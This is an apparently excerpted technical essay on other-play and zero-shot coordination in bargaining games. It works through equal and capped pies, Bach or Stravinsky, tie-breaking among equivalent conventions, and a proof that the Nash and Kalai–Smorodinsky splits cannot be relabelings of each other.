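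A learner can still miss the equal split, in which both agents demand 50. Suppose the agents have learned to demand only 40 or 60, and training adjusts how often they demand each. If both demand 40 with probability p, the average total is 200p − 120p², which peaks at 83.3 when p is ⅚. Against a partner who demands 40 with that probability, demanding 50 succeeds only when the partner demands 40, so the average total is 90 × ⅚ = 75. Demanding either 40 or 60 produces 83.3, so a learner that takes small steps will not start demanding 50.

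Retraining one of the two agents would not help, because both would have to move to 50 together. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, studied games in which all players receive the same payoff. They proved that if players in equivalent positions use the same strategy, and no small change they all make together improves the payoff, then no player can improve it alone, even with a large change.

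Restarting training is a more promising remedy. When Emmons and colleagues ran learning algorithms on randomly generated games, single runs found the best known solution as rarely as 24% of the time in some groups of games, while the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. A developer training agents on the equal pie could run other-play several times and keep the agent with the highest other-play score, since a score of 100 is easy to distinguish from one of 83.3.

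Training each agent on its own share instead of the total does not remove the problem. If a partner demands 40 two thirds of the time and 60 otherwise, demanding 60 earns 60 × ⅔ = 40 on average, the same as demanding 40, which always succeeds. Every other demand earns less. Two agents that behave this way are in equilibrium and average 40 each, although both would prefer 50.

### When the players want different things

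The equal pie has an outcome that treats both players alike and that each can aim for without the other's help. Some bargaining games have no such outcome. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky discussed by Stastny and colleagues, the payoffs are (3, 2) if both players choose Bach (B), (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky (S), and again nothing if they choose different concerts.

If the developers train on the sum of the payoffs in a one-round game, meeting at either concert is worth 5, so the two concerts are interchangeable, like two identical levers. With random relabeling, each agent goes to each concert half the time, whatever its policy, and the two agents meet half the time. The average total payoff is 2.5, or 1.25 for each player.

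Keeping the payoffs separate when listing the symmetries does not raise this total. The game's only nontrivial symmetry then swaps the two players and the two concerts at once, so each agent goes to its own favorite concert with the same probability b. They meet when exactly one of them goes to its favorite, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), at most ½.

Each developer also has a reason to cheat. If player 2 chooses at random and player 1 always goes to B, they meet half the time and player 1 earns 3 × ½ = 1.5, more than the 1.25 it earns under other-play. Player 2's earnings drop to 1. The table compares this with other ways of playing.

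| How the players choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random, as under other-play | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Player 1 always chooses B, player 2 chooses at random | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both always choose their favorite | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose their favorite 60% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both follow a shared fair coin | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Hu and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to this game. They show that no developer can raise the common return by changing its learning rule. Always choosing B leaves the total at 2.5 but moves 0.25 from player 2 to player 1, a difference that would not matter in a fully cooperative game. Separate payoffs also let each developer tell the concerts apart, because its own agent prefers one of them.

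The temptation to deviate grows as the players' interests diverge. Emmons and colleagues show that their result holds approximately when the players' payoffs are nearly equal, and that the most a player could gain by deviating shrinks as the payoffs get closer. If the payoffs for the two meetings were (2.5 + ε, 2.5 − ε) and (2.5 − ε, 2.5 + ε), choosing at random would still give each player 1.25 on average, and always choosing the favorite would give 1.25 + ε/2. In the game above ε is ½, so the extra is 0.25.

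Assigning seats at random does not solve this. Emmons and colleagues compare choosing a policy before knowing one's role to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, and note that it makes the choice symmetric even when the roles are not. But players in a symmetric game can still have opposed interests. A developer whose agent might sit in either seat can train it to choose its favorite concert in both, and against a partner who chooses at random, that agent earns 1.5 in either seat.

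The developers could instead train each agent on its own payoff while keeping the random role swaps. At equilibrium, where neither agent has a reason to deviate, both choose their favorite 60% of the time. Player 1 then earns 1.2 from either choice (3 × 0.4 from B or 2 × 0.6 from S). This removes the temptation to deviate but lowers each player's payoff from 1.25 to 1.2, because the agents meet only 48% of the time.

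### What would help the players meet

The shared coin toss that Stastny and colleagues favor would solve the problem. If the players go to B on heads and to S on tails, they always meet and average 2.5 each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because going to the other concert alone gives a player zero.

Other-play can find this solution only if the developers agree beforehand on what the coin means and leave out any relabeling that would change that meaning. "Heads means B" and "heads means S" are two more conventions, and relabeling the concerts turns one into the other. If training includes that relabeling, the agents disagree about heads half the time and the total stays at 2.5. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* makes a related point about cooperative games, where removing arbitrary conventions does not by itself give agents something to coordinate on,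 so its agents use shared attention as the signal.

A compromise would also let the agents coordinate without a convention. Suppose a third concert gave each player a payoff of 1.3 if both attended. The total of 2.6 is slightly more than the 2.5 that the agents expect from choosing at random between B and S, so other-play would select it, much as it selects the 0.9 lever. Neither player could gain by going elsewhere alone, although the compromise gives each player less than meeting at either B or S would.

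Repetition helps too. Tewolde and colleagues describe a rule for repeated coordination games in which, after failing to match, each player either repeats its own last action or copies the other player's, with equal probability. If two agents used this rule for ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky and stayed together once they had met, they would fail to meet in only about one round on average. They would still have to decide whether to keep going to the same concert or take turns, which matters more to bargainers than to players with a shared reward.

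### The nearest published test

There appears to be no published work that trains agents with other-play on a bargaining game. The closest is Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, which extends other-play to agents with separate payoffs. Up to 1,000 agents in a social network try to guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. Each earns a reward for being right and another for agreeing with its neighbors. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere, including in the private clues that agents receive, is a symmetry. Each agent i maximises

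E [ Jⁱ(φ¹(π¹), …, φⁿ(πⁿ)) ],

where Jⁱ is agent i's own return and every agent draws its own relabeling.

Without other-play, a population that cared a good deal about agreement learned to answer 0 every time, regardless of the clues, and was right half the time. When Seier and colleagues used relabeling in training but switched it off for testing, a similar convention returned. The agents had learned to guess 0 first, and the random swaps had hidden this by turning half of those guesses into 1. The agents gathered and shared information as intended only when relabeling was on in both training and testing.

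The same thing could happen to bargainers. In Bach or Stravinsky with a summed reward, "always choose B" has the same other-play score as choosing at random, so training may produce either. If a developer deploys the first policy without relabeling, the agent will never coordinate with an agent from another run that always chooses S. The developer can prevent this by having the deployed agent draw a relabeling before each game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) similarly describes agents that average their policies over relabelings before they play with unfamiliar agents. An agent that demands half of the equal pie does not need this step, because the role swap leaves its demand unchanged.

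Seier and colleagues also tested whether agents could gain by deviating. They froze a trained population and retrained three randomly selected agents, one at a time. Their rewards rose by up to 20% on average, so the original populations had not reached a Nash equilibrium. The gains were largest in populations that put the most weight on accuracy. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the relabeling, since learning with many agents often stops short of equilibrium anyway. A developer of bargaining agents could run the same check by freezing one side and training the other to earn as much as it can. In one-shot Bach or Stravinsky, the retrained agent would learn to insist on its favorite concert and raise its payoff from 1.25 to 1.5, also a gain of 20%.

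## When other-play leaves several answers

Hu and colleagues' argument for other-play assumes that only one policy earns the highest score. This assumption holds for the 0.9 lever and the even split of a pie, but it can fail when players meet more than once. After a successful first round, partners can build on what they did in several ways that score equally well but are incompatible with each other.

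### A game between developers

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* turns the idea of developers who share no names into a precise game, the label-free coordination game. Its players are the developers themselves. Each receives its own copy of the same two-agent game, with the agents, actions, observations and states renamed at random. Each runs a learning algorithm on its copy and obtains policies for both seats. These policies are then translated back into the original names. If the game has symmetries, several translations are equally correct, and the rules pick one at random. Finally, developer A's policy for seat 1 plays with developer B's policy for seat 2, and both developers receive

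U = E [ J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) ],

where the average covers the random names, the random translations and the chance elements of training.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest U when every developer uses it. The developers can agree on the algorithm beforehand, but agreeing to "pull the left lever" would be useless because the levers have different names in each developer's copy of the problem.

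### Repeat or switch

In the two-stage lever game, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so under other-play both players choose at random and match half the time. A mismatch gives them nothing to build on. The players are interchangeable, so each repeats its own first choice with the same probability p, and they match only if exactly one of them does so. Their average in the second round is

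2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(1 − 2p)²,

which is at best zero, when p is ½.

After a match, they can guarantee another one in two ways. Both can repeat the lever they just pulled, or both can switch to the other lever. Neither plan depends on names, since renaming the levers leaves "repeat" and "switch" as they were. Policies that every symmetry maps to themselves in this way are equivariant. Both plans have an other-play score of

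½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = ½,

the highest possible. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to ½(1 − 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = −½.

If an algorithm learns to repeat in a fraction r of its training runs and to switch in the rest, its average cross-play score is ½(2r − 1)². This is ½ if every run learns the same plan and zero if the two plans are equally common. The paper's first main theorem is that an algorithm that learns both plans can be optimal under other-play but suboptimal in the label-free coordination problem. The paper suggests that such ties, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi scored about eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play.

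The tie exists only because there are exactly two levers. With ten levers, players who have matched cannot agree on which of the other nine to switch to, so repeating is the only best plan.

### Breaking the tie

The paper's remedy is a tie-breaking function, a shared rule that gives each policy a number based on its behavior, regardless of how the parts of the game are named. Among policies tied under other-play, only one policy and its relabeled versions can have the highest number, and the rule must select equivalent policies in every renamed copy of the game. Each developer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest number.

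The second main theorem is that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination problem. It is also an equilibrium, so no developer can gain by switching algorithms while the others keep using it. When every developer uses it, they earn the best other-play score, which is ½ in the two-stage lever game.

A tie-breaking function could favor policies whose actions in the two rounds are more alike, which would select "repeat". The paper's experiments use a more arbitrary function. A program plays 2,048 episodes with each policy and renumbers the levers in each episode by order of appearance, so the first becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. A match followed by a repeat becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 whichever lever the players used, while a match followed by a switch becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. An untrained neural network with random weights converts each renumbered episode into a number,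 and the average determines the policy's rank. All developers create the network from the same random seed, so they apply the same ranking.

The experiment used 320 policies trained with other-play. In the two-stage lever game, 51% followed one convention and 49% the other. The researchers divided the policies into ten groups of 32, each representing one developer's training runs, and measured cross-play between the groups' chosen policies. The table shows the average score for different numbers of policies available to each developer. It also covers the asymmetric lever game, in which the highest possible other-play score is 2.

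| Policies to choose from | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

Eight policies were enough in the two-stage game, because if the two conventions are equally common, the chance that all eight policies follow the lower-ranked one is only 1 in 256.

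The researchers repeated the ranking with 20 network seeds, and "repeat" ranked above "switch" with only 4 of them. If two developers each drew their own seed with those odds, r would be 0.2 and their average score only 0.18, so the method depends on the developers sharing the seed.

### What developers may agree on beforehand

A shared seed is as arbitrary as a shared name for the left lever, and the original aim was for agents to coordinate without such agreements. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* therefore concludes that the label-free coordination problem is the wrong way to formalize that aim, because arbitrary tie-breaking solves it. According to the paper, tie-breaking could still be useful if a central authority recommended one function to everybody, or developers might already share a natural preference for simple plans, which would favor "repeat".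 The paper instead proposes that developers share only high-level ideas and write their own code, with their own seeds and parameters, though it acknowledges that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

In the asymmetric lever game, even a sensible tie-breaking function would not help, because the policy the researchers would prefer is not among those that tie. The game has three rounds. In the first two, the players again try to match on one of two levers. In the last, player 1 has an unrelated task that earns the pair a reward of 1, and player 2's action has no effect. This task makes the players distinguishable, so they can learn a rule such as "after a mismatch, player 2 switches levers and player 1 does not". The largest group of policies, 44%, followed this rule and repeated the same lever after a match. The rest had player 1 switch after a mismatch, had both players switch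 after a match, or did both.

The researchers think the choice of who gives way is arbitrary and would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch. But choosing at random averages 1.5 over the three rounds, while a rule about who gives way averages 2, so other-play does not select random choice.

Tie-breaking could also determine who gets more in a bargaining game. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the payoffs are (3, 2) for meeting at B and (2, 3) for meeting at S, and here we keep the two players' payoffs separate. If player 1 also has a small chore at the end that is worth the same to both players, swapping the players and the concerts together is no longer a symmetry, so other-play becomes ordinary self-play. "Always meet at B" and "always meet at S" both give the highest total payoff, so a tie-breaking function would have to determine which player gets its favorite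 concert.

### Staying or taking turns

Even without a chore, repeating Bach or Stravinsky creates a tie. Suppose the players see each other's choices after every round, and the developers train on the total payoff with role swaps included. As in the lever game, the agents choose at random until they first meet. They can then keep going to the concert where they met or alternate between the two. Swapping the names of the concerts changes neither plan, and each plan earns a combined payoff of 5 in every later round.

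The table shows what happens in the ten rounds after a first meeting at B.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | Rounds in which they meet | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 10 | (30, 20) |
| Take turns | Take turns | 10 | (25, 25) |
| Stay | Take turns | 5 | (15, 10) |
| Take turns | Stay | 5 | (15, 10) |

If neither agent reacts to the mismatches, a mixed pair meets only half the time, the same as two agents that choose at random. Any fixed list of "same concert as the first time" and "the other concert" works as well as any other if both agents follow it, and ten rounds allow 1,024 such lists.

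Other-play treats the first two rows as equal because their totals are equal, but the players prefer different rows. After a meeting at B, player 1 prefers to stay and player 2 prefers to take turns. A tie-breaking function that favors repeated actions would select staying, while one that favors equal payoffs would select taking turns. The choice of tie-breaking function can therefore affect how fairly the payoffs are divided.

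Agents could instead react to a mismatch, but simply starting over makes matters worse. Suppose one agent's convention is to stay and the other's is to take turns, and both choose at random after a mismatch until they meet again. After each meeting they are certain to mismatch, and they then take two rounds on average to meet again, so they meet in only one round in three.

They would do better if they also reconsidered the plan. Suppose each agent picks "stay" or "take turns" at random at their first meeting and again whenever they meet after a mismatch. Half the time they pick the same plan and meet in every later round. Otherwise they lose one round to the mismatch and, on average, one more before they meet and pick again. Over a long game, they lose an average of two rounds. If instead half of all training runs learn to stay and half learn to take turns, and neither kind of agent reacts,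 random pairings lose an average of ten rounds out of 40.

Agents trained with other-play would not learn this more flexible plan, because two agents from the same run can avoid even the two-round loss by always staying. As in the asymmetric lever game, the policy that performs best with unfamiliar partners scores slightly lower in training.

### Why equal shares help players meet

Economists studied coordination without shared labels long before other-play. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analyzed repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. In their examples, players use an earlier success as a precedent to coordinate later. Players sometimes choose an early action that is inferior in itself, hoping to create a useful precedent.

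Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, added a conflict of interest. In their games, each player demands one of several fixed amounts, and everyone gets nothing if two players demand the same one. The two-player version is a form of Bach or Stravinsky, and the researchers also describe these games as a demand game with a limited set of demands. The players start in identical positions and follow the same strategy, so only chance can lead them to make different demands. Once their demands differ, they can use that difference to coordinate.

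Players take longer to reach their first success if they expect the winner of the first round to keep the larger amount forever, because both hold out for it. They have little reason to hold out if they expect to take turns getting it.

The repeated Bach or Stravinsky game shows how much this matters. Suppose each agent now maximises its own payoff, and after every round the game continues with probability 11/12, so it lasts 12 rounds on average. If the players will stay where they first meet, meeting at a player's favorite concert is worth 36 to that player and meeting at the other concert is worth 24. Let b be the probability that a player goes to its favorite before they have met, and let V be its expected payoff. In equilibrium both choices are equally good:

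V = 36(1 − b) + (11/12)bV = 24b + (11/12)(1 − b)V.

The solution is b ≈ 0.86 and V ≈ 23.7. Each player insists on its favorite about 86% of the time, so until they first meet, they have only a 24% chance of meeting in each round. If they take turns after the first meeting, that meeting is worth 30.3 to the player who gets its favorite and 29.7 to the other. Then b falls to 0.53, the chance of meeting rises to 50%, and each player expects 27.7. Taking turns is better for both players, even though their combined payoff after the first meeting is the same.

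Greater patience does not remove the loss from unequal shares. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that when players use the same rule in every round before their first success, no efficient but unequal division can come close to being an equilibrium of this kind. In a two-player game where one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, neither the first winner nor the first loser can expect an average of more than ¾ per round, however patient they are. The researchers credit the basic insight for two players to earlier work by the economist Bhaskar.

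This gives developers a reason, independent of the random seed, to prefer taking turns, but it does not determine the exact order. Strict alternation slightly favors whichever player gets its preferred outcome first, because the game may end at any time. Very patient players can divide the payoffs more evenly by always giving the better outcome to whoever is behind, which produces the order ABBABAAB and so on. That sequence never settles into a cycle, so Kuzmics and colleagues expect people to prefer simple alternation.

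Simplicity alone would not rule out staying. One standard measure counts the internal states a strategy needs, and both plans need three: choose at random, go to B and go to S. They differ only in whether a player remains in one of the last two states or moves between them.

### What people do

Kuzmics and colleagues tested their theory with students at Caltech, who played anonymously for money. In the two-player games, when a pair succeeded, one player got 30 points and the other got either 10 or 1. After their first success, 81% of pairs took turns perfectly until the end, and 89% were taking turns by the end. In one session, the screen showed players how far ahead or behind they were, to encourage the pair to compensate whoever was behind. Even there, 74% of pairs simply alternated from their first success onwards.

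Groups of three found it harder to take turns. When players saw only their own payoffs, 3% of groups kept up a perfect rotation or a similar scheme after their first success. When they could also see each other's choices after that success, 30% did. Seeing what the others tried to do therefore seems to matter a good deal when several orders are possible.

People also need to expect their partners to recognise the plan. Kuzmics and colleagues describe experiments by Blume and Gneezy in which many people found the best plan in a twice-repeated game with three actions, but most failed when there were nine. Some did not see it, and others saw it but doubted that their partner would.

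Taking turns may therefore be a good choice for an agent that bargains with people, at least people like these students. Other-play would not lead an agent to take turns, because training on the total payoff does not break the tie.

### A signal from the partner's attention

Agents can also settle an arbitrary choice during the episode if they can observe something about each other. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), a method from October 2026 that uses attention as the signal. Each agent's neural network maps the parts of the scene it is focusing on, and the agent's partner receives this map at the next step. Because other-play relabels the two agents' views differently, the program translates the map from one view to the other. Training also encourages each agent to focus on objects that its partner will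 soon focus on.

The simplest test is a card game. Two agents see five cards, point at cards for seven steps, and then each privately picks one, earning 1 if they pick the same card. Agents trained by self-play always pick the same card as their training partner but do no better than chance with agents from other runs. Agents trained with other-play do only as well as chance with both, because nothing distinguishes one card from another. MATE agents scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play.

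The other tests were a foraging game in which the two agents must collect each apple together and a cooking game in which only one agent sees the recipe.

| Game | Self-play training: self-play score | Self-play training: cross-play score | MATE: self-play score | MATE: cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

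In the cooking game, plain other-play scored 116.8 in cross-play. The advantage was smaller than in the card game, partly because the agents' fields of view overlapped in only about 262 of 400 steps.

In the card game, MATE needed all its parts. Without other-play, the agents scored perfectly in self-play but at chance in cross-play, so they had turned attention into another private code. Agents without the partner's map, or without the training that ties attention to objects, stayed at chance. The method requires a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and the researchers tested the method only with AI partners.

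### When both sides want to be followed

In all three tests the agents share a reward, so an agent loses nothing by following its partner's attention to a different card. In Bach or Stravinsky, each agent would rather be followed, so an agent that wants to go to B has a reason to keep looking at B to insist on it.

A simple model shows how much such a signal could still help. Before a one-shot game, each player signals either its favorite concert or the other one. If both signal the same concert, they go there. If not, they play as they would without signals, choosing their favorite 60% of the time, which is worth 1.2 to each. Let h be the probability that a player signals its favorite. In equilibrium both signals are equally good:

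3(1 − h) + 1.2h = 2h + 1.2(1 − h).

This gives h ≈ 0.69 and raises each player's expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.75. A second chance to signal after a disagreement raises it to 1.96, and further chances bring it closer to 2 but never above. A shared fair coin would give each player 2.5. The players still fail to meet about one time in five, because the more chances they have, the more firmly each insists on its favorite. Kuzmics and colleagues describe the same pattern in a 1987 result by Farrell, where no number of rounds of talk guarantees coordination.

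Two developers who both train on the total payoff could avoid this contest. Their agents would have no reason to insist on one concert, and if they chose each concert equally often, each player could average close to 2.5. But an agent trained to follow its partner's attention is easy to exploit. A rival trained on its own payoff could look only at its favorite concert and earn 3 every time, leaving the follower with 2. A coin flip avoids this weakness because neither agent can influence the result.

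## Why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits are not relabelings

In the capped pie, one developer's agents settle on the Nash split of (50, 50) and the other's on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of (66.7, 33.3). No relabeling turns one split into the other, because of properties that the two rules have in common. If one did, other-play would penalise both splits, as it penalises a 60–40 convention in the uncapped pie, and push the agents towards a convention they could share.

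### The proof

Let S be the set of feasible payoff pairs, d the disagreement point and F(S, d) the pair that a rule picks. A relabeling can change payoff pairs in two ways. Swapping the players exchanges the two payoffs, and changing a player's units multiplies that player's payoff by a positive factor and may add a constant. Renaming actions, observations or states leaves the payoffs unchanged. Let T be the combined effect of a relabeling on payoff pairs.

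1. Relabeling the game relabels the answer: F(T(S), T(d)) = T(F(S, d)). This follows from two properties that Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls anonymity and scale invariance. Anonymity means that exchanging the players' payoffs in the problem exchanges them in the answer. Scale invariance means the same for a change of units. The Nash product has both properties because the order of multiplication doesn't matter and a change of units multiplies every product of gains by the same factor. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has them because it compares only fractions of each player's best gain.
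2. A symmetry leaves the game unchanged, so T(S) = S and T(d) = d. Putting this into the first step gives F(S, d) = T(F(S, d)), which means that the symmetry leaves the rule's answer where it is.
3. Call the Nash outcome N and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome K. Every symmetry satisfies T(N) = N. If some symmetry also carried N to K, then N and K would be the same point.

Other-play relabels policies only by symmetries, so it can never produce a Kalai–Smorodinsky partner for a Nash bargainer by relabeling the bargainer's own policy.

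### Where the two rules agree

With two players, a stronger result holds: if a game has a role swap in any units, the two rules pick the same outcome. To see why, set both disagreement payoffs to zero. A role swap then has the form

T(x₁, x₂) = (k·x₂, m·x₁)

for some positive numbers k and m. Applying it twice multiplies both payoffs by km. The feasible set has to stay the same size, so km = 1. If we now multiply player 2's payoffs by k, the swap becomes a plain exchange of the two numbers, and the feasible set is symmetric in the ordinary sense. Both rules must give the players equal payoffs in a symmetric problem, and only one efficient outcome does that.

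So where the two rules pick different splits, the game has no role swap, whatever units the developers use. Any symmetries it has leave every payoff pair unchanged. Nash allowed for units in 1950 by counting a problem as symmetric if some choice of utility scales makes it symmetric.

Many simple bargains can be made symmetric by changing the units of the players' payoffs. This is always possible when the efficient outcomes form a straight line from one player's best outcome to the other's, and each player gets only its disagreement payoff at the other's best outcome. Rachmilevitch notes that on these triangular problems, every efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule gives each player half of its best possible gain. Two developers who bargain only over such problems could therefore hold different principles for years without finding out.

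The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give different splits when one player's payoffs have a different shape from the other's. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union wants a low tariff and the candidate a high one, and both get zero if they disagree. With payoffs of 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate, both rules give a tariff of 0.5. If the candidate is risk-averse and its payoff is √t, the Nash rule gives a tariff of 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 0.38.

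This second version has no role swap. Each side's best payoff is 1, so the units already match and the only possible swap is a plain exchange of payoffs. A tariff of 0.25 gives the Union 0.75 and the candidate 0.5. No tariff reverses these payoffs, because giving the Union 0.5 requires a tariff of at most 0.5, while giving the candidate 0.75 requires one of at least 0.5625.

The two recommended tariffs are only five percentage points apart, but that is enough to prevent a deal in a demand game. A Nash agent for the Union would accept at most 0.33, while a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent for the candidate would insist on at least 0.38.

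### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only rules that treat the players alike. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the Nash rule, which raise each player's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. In the uncapped pie, a developer who weighted player 1 at 0.7 and player 2 at 0.3 would aim for (70, 30), and one who reversed the weights would aim for (30, 70). Swapping the players turns one outcome into the other, so other-play would score both conventions at 65 and move the agents to the even split, which scores 100. Other-play can remove this favoritism because the disagreement is about who gets the larger share. It cannot resolve the disagreement between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky developers, which is about what counts as an equal share.

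The proof also depends on which changes of payoffs count as harmless. It allows multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive factor and adding a constant. Someone who cared only about each player's ranking of outcomes could allow any increasing transformation, and the proof would then fail. Kıbrıs illustrates this with the first tariff game, where the efficient payoffs add up to 1. Replacing the candidate's payoff u with √u and the Union's payoff v with 1 − √(1 − v) keeps the sum at 1, so the set of efficient payoffs is unchanged. But the even split (0.5, 0.5) moves to about 0.71 for the candidate and 0.29 for the Union.

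This transformation moves every point except disagreement and the two outcomes in which one side takes everything. Kıbrıs credits the underlying result to Shapley, who showed that with two players, a rule unaffected by any such transformation must always choose disagreement or always favor the same player. In the second tariff game, a suitable transformation could carry the Nash tariff to the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff, but if that made the two relabelings, almost every compromise would be a relabeling of every other.

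The three steps of the proof work for any number of players, but the stronger result requires exactly two. Suppose three players divide 120 units and player 3 gains nothing from receiving more than 30. The Nash rule gives (45, 45, 30). The players' best possible payoffs are 120, 120 and 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (53.3, 53.3, 13.3). The rules give different splits even though players 1 and 2 are interchangeable. Other-play would make those two players' demands equal but would not determine how much player 3 should get.

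The proof assumes a convex feasible set and rules that pick a single outcome. Without lotteries, the set may not be convex, and the Nash rule can then pick several outcomes. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) studies this case and lets the Nash rule return every outcome with the highest product. A symmetry may then exchange one Nash outcome with another, and other-play would be relevant to how the Nash developer's own agents coordinate on one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still picks one point in this setting. Every symmetry keeps that point fixed, so none can exchange it with a different outcome that the Nash rule picks.

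### The capped pie under other-play

The corners of the capped pie are (0, 0), (100, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50). A role swap would have to match player 1's best payoff of 100 with player 2's best payoff of 50, which leaves only one possibility:

T(x₁, x₂) = (2x₂, x₁/2).

This sends (50, 50) to (100, 25), which would take 125 units, so the capped pie has no role swap. Rescaling can't remove the asymmetry, because player 1 can still get half of its maximum when player 2 gets its full maximum, but player 2 gets nothing when player 1 gets its full maximum.

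Renaming demands doesn't produce a symmetry either. Player 1 can demand any amount up to 100 and player 2 any amount up to 50, on a grid fine enough to include both rules' splits. As in the uncapped pie, no two demands can be exchanged. Since the players' roles can't be swapped, other-play is the same as self-play. The table compares the other-play scores of three conventions with and without the cap, using total payoffs.

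| Demands of players 1 and 2 | Score in the uncapped pie | Score in the capped pie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 66.7 and 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 90 and 10 | 55 | 100 |

In the uncapped pie, other-play rules out every unequal split. In the capped pie, it can't rule out even 90–10, a split that none of the usual bargaining rules would pick. If each developer instead trains its agent towards its own rule, adding other-play changes neither agent, and the mixed pairings still average 41.7.

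There are also more than two reasonable answers to choose from. Rachmilevitch describes a family of rules, due to the economist Joel Sobel, that connects the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Let y₁ and y₂ be the players' gains as fractions of their best possible gains. Each rule in the family maximises

[ ½y₁ᵃ + ½y₂ᵃ ]^(1/a)

for some number a no greater than 1. The Nash solution is the limit as a approaches zero, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the limit as a falls without bound. In the capped pie, a = −1 gives (58.6, 41.4), and lowering a from zero moves the answer steadily from (50, 50) towards (66.7, 33.3). Every rule in the family treats the players alike and ignores units, so by the same proof none of these splits is a relabeling of another.

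A developer might train with a role swap anyway because they think fairness requires it. Both players would then have to demand the same number, and the best such demand is 50, which gives the Nash split. But if the developer records player 2's payoffs in half-units, the best common demand is 66.7. That is 33.3 of player 2's original units, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. Training with a false symmetry therefore imposes the egalitarian rule in whatever units the developer chose.

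### Why asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky cannot test this

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the two meetings pay (4, 1) and (2, 2), would not test the claim, because a Nash developer and a Kalai–Smorodinsky developer would have no disagreement for other-play to resolve. With a shared coin or turn-taking, both rules recommend (3, 1.5). They agree because doubling player 2's payoffs makes the two players' roles interchangeable, so both rules must choose the point where player 1 gets twice as much as player 2 in the original units.

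Agents can still clash in this game for other reasons. Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs of agents on a repeated version with LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its updates will affect the other's learning. The agents remembered only the previous round. Nearly all pairs ended up always choosing Bach, alternating, or always choosing Stravinsky, with payoffs close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) and (2, 2) respectively. Average payoffs were (2.69, 1.34) in self-play and (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select (3, 1.5), so none of this large loss comes from a conflict between them.

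Removing lotteries and turn-taking separates the rules, but not usefully. The players' payoffs multiply to 4 at either meeting, so the Nash rule as Xu and Yoshihara define it picks both. Their version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (2, 1), which the players could reach only by discarding some payoff. A useful test needs a game that stays asymmetric after any change of units and in which each rule picks an efficient outcome. The capped pie meets both conditions.

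### Would other-play retreat to something safe?

In the lever game, other-play gives up the levers that pay 1 and chooses the one that pays 0.9. One might hope that it would show the same caution in the capped pie. Suppose the players can also sign a standard contract worth 90 in total, which takes effect only if both choose it. If each developer is equally likely to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their agents average

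(100 + 100 + 0 + 83.3) / 4 = 70.8

without the contract, so both developers would gain if their agents always signed it.

Other-play will not find this solution. It rejects the better levers only because they are interchangeable. Relabeling cannot turn one split of the capped pie into the other, so each split still scores 100 under other-play, while the contract scores only 90.

Other-play's choice can depend on payoffs being exactly equal, as a game from Tewolde and colleagues shows. Two players each choose a color and earn points only if they match: 12 for yellow, blue or green, and 10 for red. Choosing at random among the three better colors averages 4, so red is the sensible choice, like the 0.9 lever. If the three colors are instead worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1, they are no longer symmetric, and other-play would choose the one worth 12.1. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by van Damme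 that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason for both players to choose red. In the capped pie, a similar argument for the standard contract would rest on uncertainty about the other developer's rule, which the other-play objective leaves out.

### Different routes to the same payoffs

The proof concerns payoffs. A symmetry that leaves a payoff pair unchanged may still change the policies that produce it, and other-play remains useful in that case.

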